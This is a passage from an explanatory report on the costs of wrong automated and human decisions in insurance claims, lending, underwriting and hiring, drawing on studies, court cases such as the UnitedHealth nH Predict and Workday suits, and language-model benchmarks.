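In 2023, Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). A patient who pays for a skilled nursing stay herself loses roughly $16,000. The $20,000 in the earlier examples is therefore reasonable for the care alone, but too low if the patient goes without care and suffers lasting harm.

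An insurer that denies a nursing stay usually saves less than the full price of the stay because it offers cheaper care instead. In 2018, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, paid an average of $11,592 for a nursing stay and $3,089 for nursing and therapy at home, a difference of about $8,500. At the appeal rates of June 2024, 829 of every 1,000 nursing denials stand. If all 829 patients received care at home, insurers would save about $7 million, before the cost of appeals and longer hospital stays. Much of this saving may be legitimate, since some patients recover well at home. But the insurer saves the same amount whether a denial was right or wrong, so it can't identify its mistakes from its accounts.

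A successful appeal undoes only part of the harm from a wrong denial. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average, and according to LeadingAge, 17% of nursing appeals took ten days or more. Patients often wait in the hospital, where many plans charge them for each day. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* quotes the inspector general's finding that the extra days can also raise costs for hospitals and Medicare.

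Nursing home residents bear more of this cost than other patients. Insurers denied skilled nursing care to 40% of the residents who requested it and to 11% of the other patients who did. Some insurers argued that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional therapy there. Others argued that residents with severe conditions could not take part in daily therapy. Either argument may be true of a particular patient, but a resident with dementia is also unlikely to manage her own appeal.

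The 2022 audit includes several cases in which the price of care was a poor guide to the harm of denying or delaying it. One insurer denied a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had supplied a cane within the past five years. The physicians found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer delayed a scan by five weeks for a patient with endometrial cancer, although her doctors needed it to determine the cancer's stage.

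The physicians in the audit judged whether patients needed the care but did not assess what happened to those who went without it, so there is no measured rate of falls, infections or deaths to put into the threshold formula. The auditors couldn't estimate the total financial cost either, because many of the files contained no prices.

Contesting a denied claim cost providers about $57 on average in 2023, according to a survey-based estimate by Premier, a company that serves hospitals. That is trivial for a $16,000 nursing stay but half the price of the walker. Providers may therefore leave small denials unchallenged even when they are plainly wrong.

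### What it costs to pay invalid claims

If insurers approved everything, they would pay for a lot of care that patients don't need. In 2014, traditional Medicare began testing prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips in some states. The test saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF, and the government extended it nationwide. After an audit, HHS OIG recommended that Pinnacle, a skilled nursing provider, refund $31.2 million for claims that did not meet Medicare's requirements, but Pinnacle disagreed.

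Some of the best evidence on this trade-off comes from prescription drugs. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income Medicare members who were assigned to drug plans at random. Patients whose plan required prior authorization for a drug used it about 27% less. Prior authorization saved $96 per member a year in drug spending and created about $10 in paperwork costs. About half of the patients who gave up the drug switched to a related one, and the other half took nothing. Whether the savings are worthwhile depends largely on how much the patients who took nothing needed the drug.

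Wrongly denying a $16,000 nursing stay and wrongly approving one cost about the same amount of money. The case for stricter thresholds on denials depends on who bears the loss. The insurer can spread the cost of a wrong approval over millions of members and taxpayers, while the cost of a wrong denial falls on one patient.

### The naviHealth and Cigna cases

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. It adds that there is still little concrete evidence of how well these tools work. A government trial that began in January 2026 may not provide much more. The trial uses AI and similar technology to check requests in traditional Medicare in six states, but it introduces prior authorization for the selected services at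 the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of having any check at all.

The closest available figures for an AI-assisted process are for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that handles requests for several insurers and has an algorithm called nH Predict. NaviHealth processed half of the nursing requests in the inspector general's study and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% of requests that insurers decided internally and 9% of those that other contractors handled. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

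These figures do not measure the algorithm's error rate. If patients appealed naviHealth's nursing denials as often as those issued by others, the overturn rate for the others' denials was about 92%, so nearly all appealed nursing denials were overturned regardless of who issued them. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. According to sworn evidence that a federal court has accepted, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, so its highest denial rates came from decisions made without the algorithm.

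That evidence comes from a lawsuit by patients and their families, who allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance contracts. Their original complaint, from November 2023, alleged a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With so few appeals, the error rate across all denials could be almost anything.

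The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. However, InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says the health news outlet STAT reported that managers gave staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If so, staff could have little freedom to disagree with the algorithm, even if a person signs every denial.

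No court has decided whether this happened. The judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of nH Predict's role for later in the case. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the algorithm. The increase fits the allegation, but the company changed its contractor and its software together, so we can't tell from the increase which change caused it.

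The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, expected savings, staff incentives and internal oversight, but not the tool's source code or data. The trial could therefore show how staff used the tool without showing how accurate it was. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue as a class, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) gives one measure of damages as the amount that members overpaid for their plans because of the alleged misconduct, which would include members who never had a claim denied.

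Cigna's PxDx system was simpler. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it compared the diagnosis on each bill with a list of tests and treatments the insurer accepted for that diagnosis. When the billed test or treatment wasn't on the list, doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, while five minutes per file would have taken 25,000 hours.

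Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and is not AI. It also said that PxDx checks low-cost procedures after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The last point is fair, but a denial after treatment can leave the patient with the bill. Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled on whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, not on whether they were true or how many of the denials were wrong.

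### Motor and property claims

Motor and property insurers can more easily justify automatic payment, because many claims are small and the insurer bears the loss if it pays too much. Suppose an insurer automatically pays all claims below $1,000, the average payment is $400, and checking a claim costs $40. By the threshold formula, even a perfect check is worthwhile only if more than 10% of these claims are invalid.

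The calculation assumes that the limit doesn't change who claims. If word spreads that nobody looks at claims under $1,000, dishonest customers will submit claims for $950. If the invalid share rises to 12% and the average payment to $600, the loss is $72 per claim and automatic payment no longer makes sense. Checking a random sample of small claims would show the insurer when this starts to happen.

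Reliable figures for the share of claims that are invalid are hard to find. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, whose members include insurers, estimated in 2022 that fraud costs Americans $308.6 billion a year, including about $45 billion in property and casualty insurance, which covers cars and homes. Any such total depends heavily on assumptions about undetected fraud. Insurers also have a commercial reason to emphasize fraud, because a high estimate helps justify closer checks and more denials.

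There is even less independent evidence on wrong denials. American state regulators collect the number of motor and home claims that insurers close without payment, but this number includes valid claims for less than the excess. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes the share of complaints it upholds, which has the same selection problem as the Medicare appeals. Neither source shows which decisions were made by software. Insurers that automate payments mostly publicise how fast they pay. Lemonade, an American insurer, has advertised that its software paid some claims within seconds, but a fast payment can still be too small.

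In 2025, the FCA found that some motor insurers in Britain had paid too little for stolen and written-off cars, partly because they automatically deducted money for assumed wear and tear. It expected about 270,000 drivers to receive around £200 million in total, or roughly £740 each. The FCA did not attribute the problem to AI, and insurers can apply a fixed deduction without it. But these drivers had all received a payment, so a rule requiring human review only for denials would have missed every one of their claims.

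## What do wrong underwriting decisions cost?

The British drivers who received too little for a written-off car could compare the payment with the price of a similar car. When a lender wrongly declines someone, nobody can check the decision this way, because there is no loan to show whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the lender's data doesn't show what happened. The lender does record a loss when a borrower it wrongly accepted stops paying, so if it learns only from its own records, it will find plenty of reasons to be stricter and hardly any to be more lenient.

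Insurers have the same problem, and even their wrong acceptances can take years to show. Suppose an insurer covers a house that it thinks has a 1% chance of flooding each year, when the true chance is 2%. The house has a 90% chance of getting through the first five years without a flood, so the mistake usually looks like a good decision during that time.

Other lenders' records show some of what happens to declined applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) followed US mortgage applicants through their credit files. Within two years, 36% of those who did not get a mortgage fell at least 90 days behind on some form of credit, compared with 9.5% of those who did. So almost two-thirds of the unsuccessful applicants who had credit elsewhere avoided serious arrears, although they might have fallen behind if they had also had a mortgage. The study inferred rejections from the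 absence of a new mortgage within nine months, so some of these applicants may have changed their minds.

### A break-even point for a loan

Suppose a lender earns $6,000 on a $200,000 mortgage if the borrower repays, and loses 40% of the loan, or $80,000, if she defaults. (The 40% is the loss rate that Blattner and Nelson use in their model, and the $6,000 is invented.) If p is the probability of default, approval makes money on average when:

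(1 − p) × margin > p × loss, which is the same as p < margin ÷ (margin + loss)

With these figures, the break-even probability of default is $6,000 ÷ $86,000, or about 7%. The lender needs about 13 good loans to cover the loss on one bad one. If ten applicants each have a 10% chance of default, the lender does best to decline all ten, although nine of them would probably repay.

An approval can be right even if the borrower later defaults. Of 100 borrowers with a 2% risk of default, about two will default, but the lender is still right to approve all 100. Blattner and Nelson therefore count a decision as an error only if the lender rejected an applicant whose true risk was low enough for approval or approved one whose true risk was too high.

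The 7% break-even point is based only on the lender's gains and losses. If a repaid loan is also worth $4,000 to the borrower, the combined margin is $10,000 and the break-even point rises to about 11%. But a default hurts the borrower too, so counting her interests doesn't always lead to more approvals. If losing the home costs her $40,000, the combined loss is $120,000 and the break-even point falls to 7.7%.

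Near the break-even point, approving and declining are worth about the same to the lender, so an underwriter adds little by only rereading the file but can add a lot by getting new information. Suppose an underwriter spends $200 checking the income of each applicant with a predicted risk of 7%, and finds that half have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 12%. Approving only the lower-risk half earns the lender an average of $2,140 per applicant checked, or $1,940 after the cost of the check.

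### Human and automated underwriting compared

Car lenders commonly use two thresholds. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes systems that approve strong applications, reject weak ones and pass the rest to a credit analyst. Unlike the routing rule for the windscreen claim, this setup lets software make adverse decisions alone.

The strongest evidence on whether people would do better than an automated system comes from a randomised experiment in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). A large American car lender launched an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the system or to its underwriters. The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the 2021 conference version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), about two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. The system's default rate was 1.6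 percentage points lower, which, given the 6.8% relative difference, implies that nearly a quarter of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. These were risky borrowers, and the result may not apply to safer ones.

The underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on complex and risky ones, which firms usually send to people. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the lender had given its staff simplified guidelines for weighing risk factors, so part of the gap may come from the guidelines rather than from human judgement.

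Incentives also mattered. The lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers, and its underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan. Just below the limit, the underwriters approved riskier borrowers at lower interest rates. After three years, the system's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. An authority limit can have the same effect if staff gain from keeping a case just under it.

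The experiment measured profit and default only on loans that went ahead, so the results don't show whether the system or the underwriters turned away more people who would have repaid. The system charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of its extra profit came from borrowers paying more.

Khoei found that the comparison can reverse in a crisis. At Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the chance of automatic underwriting jumped at certain credit scores, so similar borrowers on either side of those scores had different chances of being assessed by a machine rather than a person. Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans defaulted about equally often. Afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

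That figure is very large for a sample in which only 2.7% of loans defaulted within three years. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method scales up the difference in defaults, and any error in it, to estimate the effect of automation. A broader comparison gives a more believable estimate, with default rates at fully automated lenders rising by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that also used people, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

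Khoei attributes the gap to underwriters making smaller and shorter loans when they saw layoffs coming, while the models needed new repayment data before they could adjust. The gap later narrowed. Lenders with human underwriters shifted only 2.6% of their loans from automatic to manual review, apparently because they had too few trained staff. A firm that plans to lower its escalation threshold in a crisis needs spare reviewers before it begins.

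### Tests of language models

Those studies concern conventional scoring systems. Lenders have also begun to use language models to read applicants' documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 questions adapted from users' questions to a working loan assistant. The bank statements were synthetic, but their statistics matched those of 300 real ones. The best model had an F1 score of 80.8%.

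Most errors were transactions listed that didn't belong. The top-scoring model made this error on 37% of the questions that asked for a list of transactions, but it never left out a transaction that belonged. When Toles and colleagues had it rate its confidence in each transaction and kept only those with the top rating, wrong listings fell to 29% of the questions, but transactions were now missing on 3%. A lender would have to weigh the two errors, because a wrongly listed deposit may only require the borrower to explain it, while a missed transaction can hide a debt.

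If the model got a question wrong for one applicant, it was also 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong for a second applicant as it was when it had answered correctly for the first. Correlated errors like these make an average error rate misleading.

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants to underwriters at a fictional insurer. The models completed between 30% and about 90% of 300 tasks correctly, and success fell by up to 20% when the test required consistent answers across repeated runs. When recommending products, two of the smaller models named ones that weren't in the insurer's guidelines about 60% of the time.

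Newer models may well do better on both tests. Some *MortarBench* researchers work at the mortgage firm Tidalwave, and the company Snorkel AI made the insurance test, so both companies have some commercial interest in the subject. More importantly, the tests measure agreement with reference answers, not how many bad loans or policies the errors would cause.

### How far underwriters disagree

Human underwriters also give inconsistent answers. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) drew attention to this problem in many professions. In a "noise audit", a firm gives the same cases to several employees and compares their decisions. In one such audit, 48 underwriters at a large insurer priced the same risks, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. Executives expected the quotes to differ by about 10%.

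strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% between the quotes that the insurer's underwriters set for the same risk. For example, quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55% of their average. The insurer's claims adjusters were only slightly more consistent, with a median difference of 43% between payouts for identical claims.

The audit measured disagreement, not error, because nobody knew the right price. But if two quotes for the same risk are $7,200 apart, at least one is wrong by $3,600 or more. The audit covers a single insurer and took place about a decade ago, so the 55% is not an estimate for underwriters in general. It does show that a firm can't assume its reviewers agree, and most firms could repeat the audit cheaply.

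A conventional pricing model removes this kind of variation because it always gives the same quote for the same data, but that quote may still be wrong. Sending a doubtful quote to an underwriter brings the variation back, since another underwriter would probably change it by a different amount.

### Less accurate scores for some applicants

Blattner and Nelson studied a widely used US credit score and found that it predicts default less well for minority and low-income applicants. If one applicant later falls seriously behind on her debts and another doesn't, the score ranks the second above the first about 86% of the time when both are non-minority applicants and about 80% of the time when both are minority applicants. The gap between higher-income and low-income applicants is slightly larger.

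They then estimated how often mortgage lenders made the wrong decision in each direction:

| Applicants | Approval rate | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Higher-income | 53.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Both kinds of error are more common in the disadvantaged groups, so moving the cut-off can't fix both. These estimates come from a model of lenders' decisions fitted to data from 2009 to 2017, and Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

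Training a separate model for each group left the gap in accuracy almost unchanged, because much of it comes from the credit files. Some applicants have "thin" files, with few loans or only a short history, and others have past defaults that make their future harder to predict. These differences explain about half the accuracy gap. If the score were as accurate for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise to 45.4%, closing about half the difference in approvals. Equal accuracy for low-income applicants would raise their approval rate by less than one percentage point.

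A single threshold therefore treats equal scores as equally informative when they aren't. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted default risk of 9%, just above the break-even point of 7%. One has a long credit history, and her true risk is probably between 8% and 10%. The other has little credit history, and his could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. More information is unlikely to change the first decision but could easily change the second. The lender could send applicants with long histories to an underwriter only if their predicted risk is between 6% and 8%, and those with little history if it is between 4% and 12%. This rule depends on how much credit history an applicant has, not on race, which US law bars lenders from using in their credit models.

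When an applicant's credit file is thin, the underwriter needs other evidence, such as rent payments or bank statements. When Blattner and Nelson left only the credit score in their model, wrongful rejections of low-income applicants doubled to 12.6%, although wrongful approvals fell to 7.6%.

Toles and colleagues asked their seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin, varying only the sender's name. The models flagged 16% of deposits from senders with English names and 74% of those from senders with non-English names. For names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, the figure was 92%, which fell to 53% when the same names were written in Latin letters. A lender that uses such a model to read extra documents from applicants with thin files could end up asking some of them to explain ordinary payments from relatives.

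### The wrong price

A lender or insurer can also accept the right person at the wrong price. On a $30,000 car loan over six years, charging 6% interest instead of 5% costs the borrower about $1,000. The lender records an approval and, if she keeps up the payments, a successful loan. As with the underpaid car claims, a reviewer who checked only refusals would miss the mistake.

Prices that are too high and too low don't cancel out, even if they are right on average. Suppose the right premium in the earlier example is $13,100, halfway between the two quotes, and that competitors charge this amount. The customer quoted $16,700 goes elsewhere, while the one quoted $9,500 accepts, leaving the insurer with a policy that brings in $3,600 too little. The insurer records the first customer as having chosen not to buy, although a customer with no other offer would in effect have been refused.

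Higher profits don't prove that the prices are right. The automated system in the car-loan experiment may have priced risk more accurately than the underwriters, or it may have charged some borrowers more than their risk justified. Khoei found that after the pandemic began, fully automated lenders raised their interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other lenders, and by more for borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. Borrowers who repaid would then have helped cover the losses from the models' mistakes.

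Price also affects the acceptance threshold. If the lender in the mortgage example raises its margin from $6,000 to $9,000, the break-even default probability rises from 7% to about 10%, and some applicants it used to decline become profitable. The higher payments may also make default more likely, so the lender can't set the price and the threshold separately.

To catch mispricing, a firm needs a threshold on the price itself. It could send an underwriter any quote that differs by more than, say, 15% from last year's premium or from the price given by a second, independently built model. The first test would miss an error that was already in last year's price, and the second would miss an error that both models share. The firm could also run a noise audit by submitting the same application several times with only the name or the wording changed, and having someone investigate any difference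 in price.

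## What do wrong hiring decisions cost?

An employer that rejects a good applicant may lose almost nothing, because it hires someone else who is nearly as good, whereas a lender that declines a good borrower gives up at least the interest on her loan. The rejected applicant can lose much more than the employer. Suppose she would have had a one-in-five chance of the job if a recruiter had opened her CV, and that missing it means two more months without a salary of $4,000 a month. Her expected loss is $1,600. If the person hired instead does work worth $500 less than hers would have been, the employer's expected loss is $100.

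A fixed number of vacancies also makes a wrong rejection hard to define. Suppose 50 of the 400 applicants for one post would do the job well. The employer must reject 49 of them, however carefully it chooses. An insurer that finds 49 valid claims among its refusals can pay them all, but an employer that adds one applicant to a shortlist usually has to remove another. Much of what one good applicant loses goes to another, so the harm is fairly small unless the same people are rejected repeatedly, in which case it is large.

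This makes it hard to assign a consequence level to a rejection. The authority table puts leaving an applicant off a shortlist at level 3, but the harm depends on how long they have been out of work and what other employers have decided, and the recruiter usually knows neither.

### The same tool at many employers

Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants. If ten employers used ten different tools with this error rate, and the tools' errors were unrelated, only about six in a million suitable applicants would be rejected by all ten. If the employers all used the same tool with the same settings to look for the same skills, they would all reject the same 30%. Real employers fall somewhere in between. Finding out where would require data on many employers' decisions about the same people, which no single employer has.

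Sharing a tool can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021) showed in a mathematical model that two firms can make worse hires overall by using the same ranking algorithm, because the second firm to choose repeats the first one's mistakes. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

Derek Mobley, who has worked in finance and IT support, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes one application he sent at 12:55 a.m., which the employer rejected within the hour. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* quotes him on the financial and emotional stress that followed.

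A rejection at that hour suggests automation, but a long run of rejections is weaker evidence of a faulty tool. If every employer interviewed 5% of its applicants at random, about one in 170 people who sent 100 applications would get no interviews. With millions of people looking for work, this would happen to many of them by chance.

### What a bad hire costs

Recruitment firms often put the cost of a bad hire at 30% of the employee's first-year earnings. They usually attribute this to the US Department of Labor without naming a study or year, so readers can't check it. Another common figure, about $15,000, comes from a 2017 survey by CareerBuilder, a recruitment website, which asked employers what their bad hires had cost. Few firms track this cost, so many of the answers were probably guesses, and CareerBuilder has a commercial interest in a high number.

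Boushey and Glynn (2012) give better-supported figures in *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees*. Their review of 30 case studies found that replacing a worker typically costs about a fifth of the annual salary, with 16% in low-paid jobs and up to 213% for senior executives. But an employer pays this cost whenever anyone leaves, including a good worker who moves to another city, and it doesn't include the damage a bad employee does before leaving. None of these figures can be used directly in the threshold formula as the cost of an error.

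Employers can often make a better estimate from their own records. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work, where the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Suppose training takes four weeks and costs $600 a week. If a worker stays 14 weeks, ten of them after training, the employer spends $240 on training per productive week. If a worker stays 17.5 weeks, the employer spends $178. Over ten productive weeks, hiring the first worker instead of the second costs about $600, far below $15,000.

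### When managers overrule a test

Hoffman and colleagues also examined what happens when managers disagree with an algorithm. Fifteen firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on the answers that had best predicted performance in earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone. The data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

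The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, which allowed a comparison between workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, or about 14% longer in an analysis of completed jobs only. The test was a questionnaire that predates language models, so the result is stronger evidence for structured testing than for any current AI product.

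The study counts an exception each time a manager passes over an applicant for one with a lower rating. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. She has passed over seven greens for the yellow, so she has made seven exceptions. The maximum would have been 40, if she had hired four yellows, so her exception rate is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. The average rate across applicant pools was 22%.

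Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even after adjustment for the applicants available to them. Where the firms measured output per hour, these hires were no more productive. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, their hires should have been better.

The firms didn't assign exceptions at random, though. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined her offer would appear to have overruled the test. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that recruiters improve every decision they can change. An employer could limit the number of exceptions per manager, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest considering, and track how those hires turn out.

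### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

An employer learns how well applicants interview only if it interviews them. A model trained on past interviews will therefore tend to favour people like those the firm already knows. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested an alternative on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company.

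Their alternative scores applicants higher when its predictions about them are less certain. Suppose a model predicts that one applicant has a 30% chance of getting and accepting an offer after an interview, give or take 3 points, and that another has a 25% chance, give or take 15. A standard model picks the first applicant, but the exploring model compares the top of each range, 33% and 40%, and picks the second. Even if she does badly, the model gains data about similar applicants.

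| Who selects the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

On these estimates, the exploring model produces about 50 fewer hires per 1,000 interviews than the standard model, but 170 more than the recruiters. When it had no information on race, ethnicity or gender, it also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

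Li and colleagues ran both models on past applications, so neither model chose real interviewees. For applicants the firm had never interviewed, Li and colleagues had to infer the outcome from similar applicants it had interviewed. Recruiters might have spotted something in the CVs that the data missed, but this is less likely because the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those who got past strict screeners did no better afterwards than those who got past lenient ones.

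A "good" applicant here is mostly one the firm's own interviewers liked. If those interviewers undervalue some kinds of people, both models will learn to do the same. Among a small group of hires with performance ratings, the models' scores seemed to predict good work better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but the sample is too selective to confirm this.

### AI interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a much larger experiment with live applicants. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% higher retention after 30 days. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the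 AI.

The experiment gives good evidence that software can collect useful information for a person to judge. It doesn't show what happens when software rejects applicants on its own. The jobs were also fairly standard, and a month is a short time to judge a hire.

In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to either ordinary CV screening or an AI video interview. About 53% of the candidates from the AI route passed a final human interview, compared with 29% from the CV route. The interviewers didn't know which route each candidate had taken. Few applicants reached the final interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

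### Qualified people filtered out

The best-known evidence that software screens out good applicants is *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. It surveyed more than 2,000 executives and 8,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Germany. Among employers, 88% agreed that their systems filtered out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because the candidates didn't match the exact criteria. About half excluded people with an employment gap of more than six months.

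The 88% is the share of employers who believe the problem exists. Many articles have misreported it as the share of qualified applicants that software rejects. The figure would be the same if each of those employers lost only one good applicant a year. The survey is also from before language models became common in hiring. Newer systems can recognise that someone who "ran the monthly payroll" has payroll experience, which a keyword filter might miss, but an employer can still combine them with a crude rule about career gaps.

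Recruiters also screen out good candidates. In the study by Li and colleagues, candidates chosen by the models yielded roughly three times as many hires per interview as those chosen by recruiters, which implies that the firm had been rejecting many people it would have hired if it had interviewed them.

### The four-fifths rule

Under a test adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any sex, racial or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). The ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which is below 0.8. If 24 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.8.

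An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that its selection method is job-related, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee that a court will find the method lawful. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can sue without the agencies. The 1978 guidelines don't cover age or disability.

The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but group A averages 60 and group B averages 57.

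| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of rejection rates (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 76% | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 16% | 10% | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.47 | 1.0 |

The scores are the same in every row, yet the tool passes the test at a cut-off of 50 and fails it badly at 80. Comparing rejection rates gives the opposite impression, because a high cut-off rejects nearly everyone in both groups. A vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.90, but a customer who interviewed only the top 2% would get about half that. A bias test is therefore valid only near the cut-off the tester used.

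The ratio is also unreliable when few people are selected. Suppose a recruiter reads the top 20 of 400 names, with 200 applicants from each group. A split of 11 to 9 gives a ratio of 0.82 and passes the test, but moving one place to the larger group gives 0.67 and fails. A completely random ranking would fail about half the time. An employer needs to combine results from many vacancies before it can learn much from the ratio.

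### Who answers for a vendor's threshold?

Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the employers that rejected him. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argues that it sells software and its customers make the decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. US discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and she held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because he claimed that the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, rather than just applying an employer's criteria by rote. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she found no adequate allegation that it intended to discriminate.

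She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that deliberately screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know about the screening, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

In May 2025 the judge in the case gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss newer claims, including one that the software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability or illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports that the applicants asked for class status in September. On 10 November Workday opposed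 this and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the November filings. Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, so a court would have to examine the cases job by job. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, since most applications end in rejection or silence under any system. Comparing pass rates by group would be a better test, but Workday says the data the applicants obtained contain no ages.

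The argument about configuration may help Workday, but it weakens its customers' position. An employer that chooses the cut-off, or accepts the default, can hardly blame the vendor for it. Under the 2024 ruling, the agent's liability is added to the employer's, so both could be liable for the same rejection. Their contract should state who sets the cut-off, who may change it, who tests the pass rates at that setting and who keeps the data for those tests.

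### Where should a person look?

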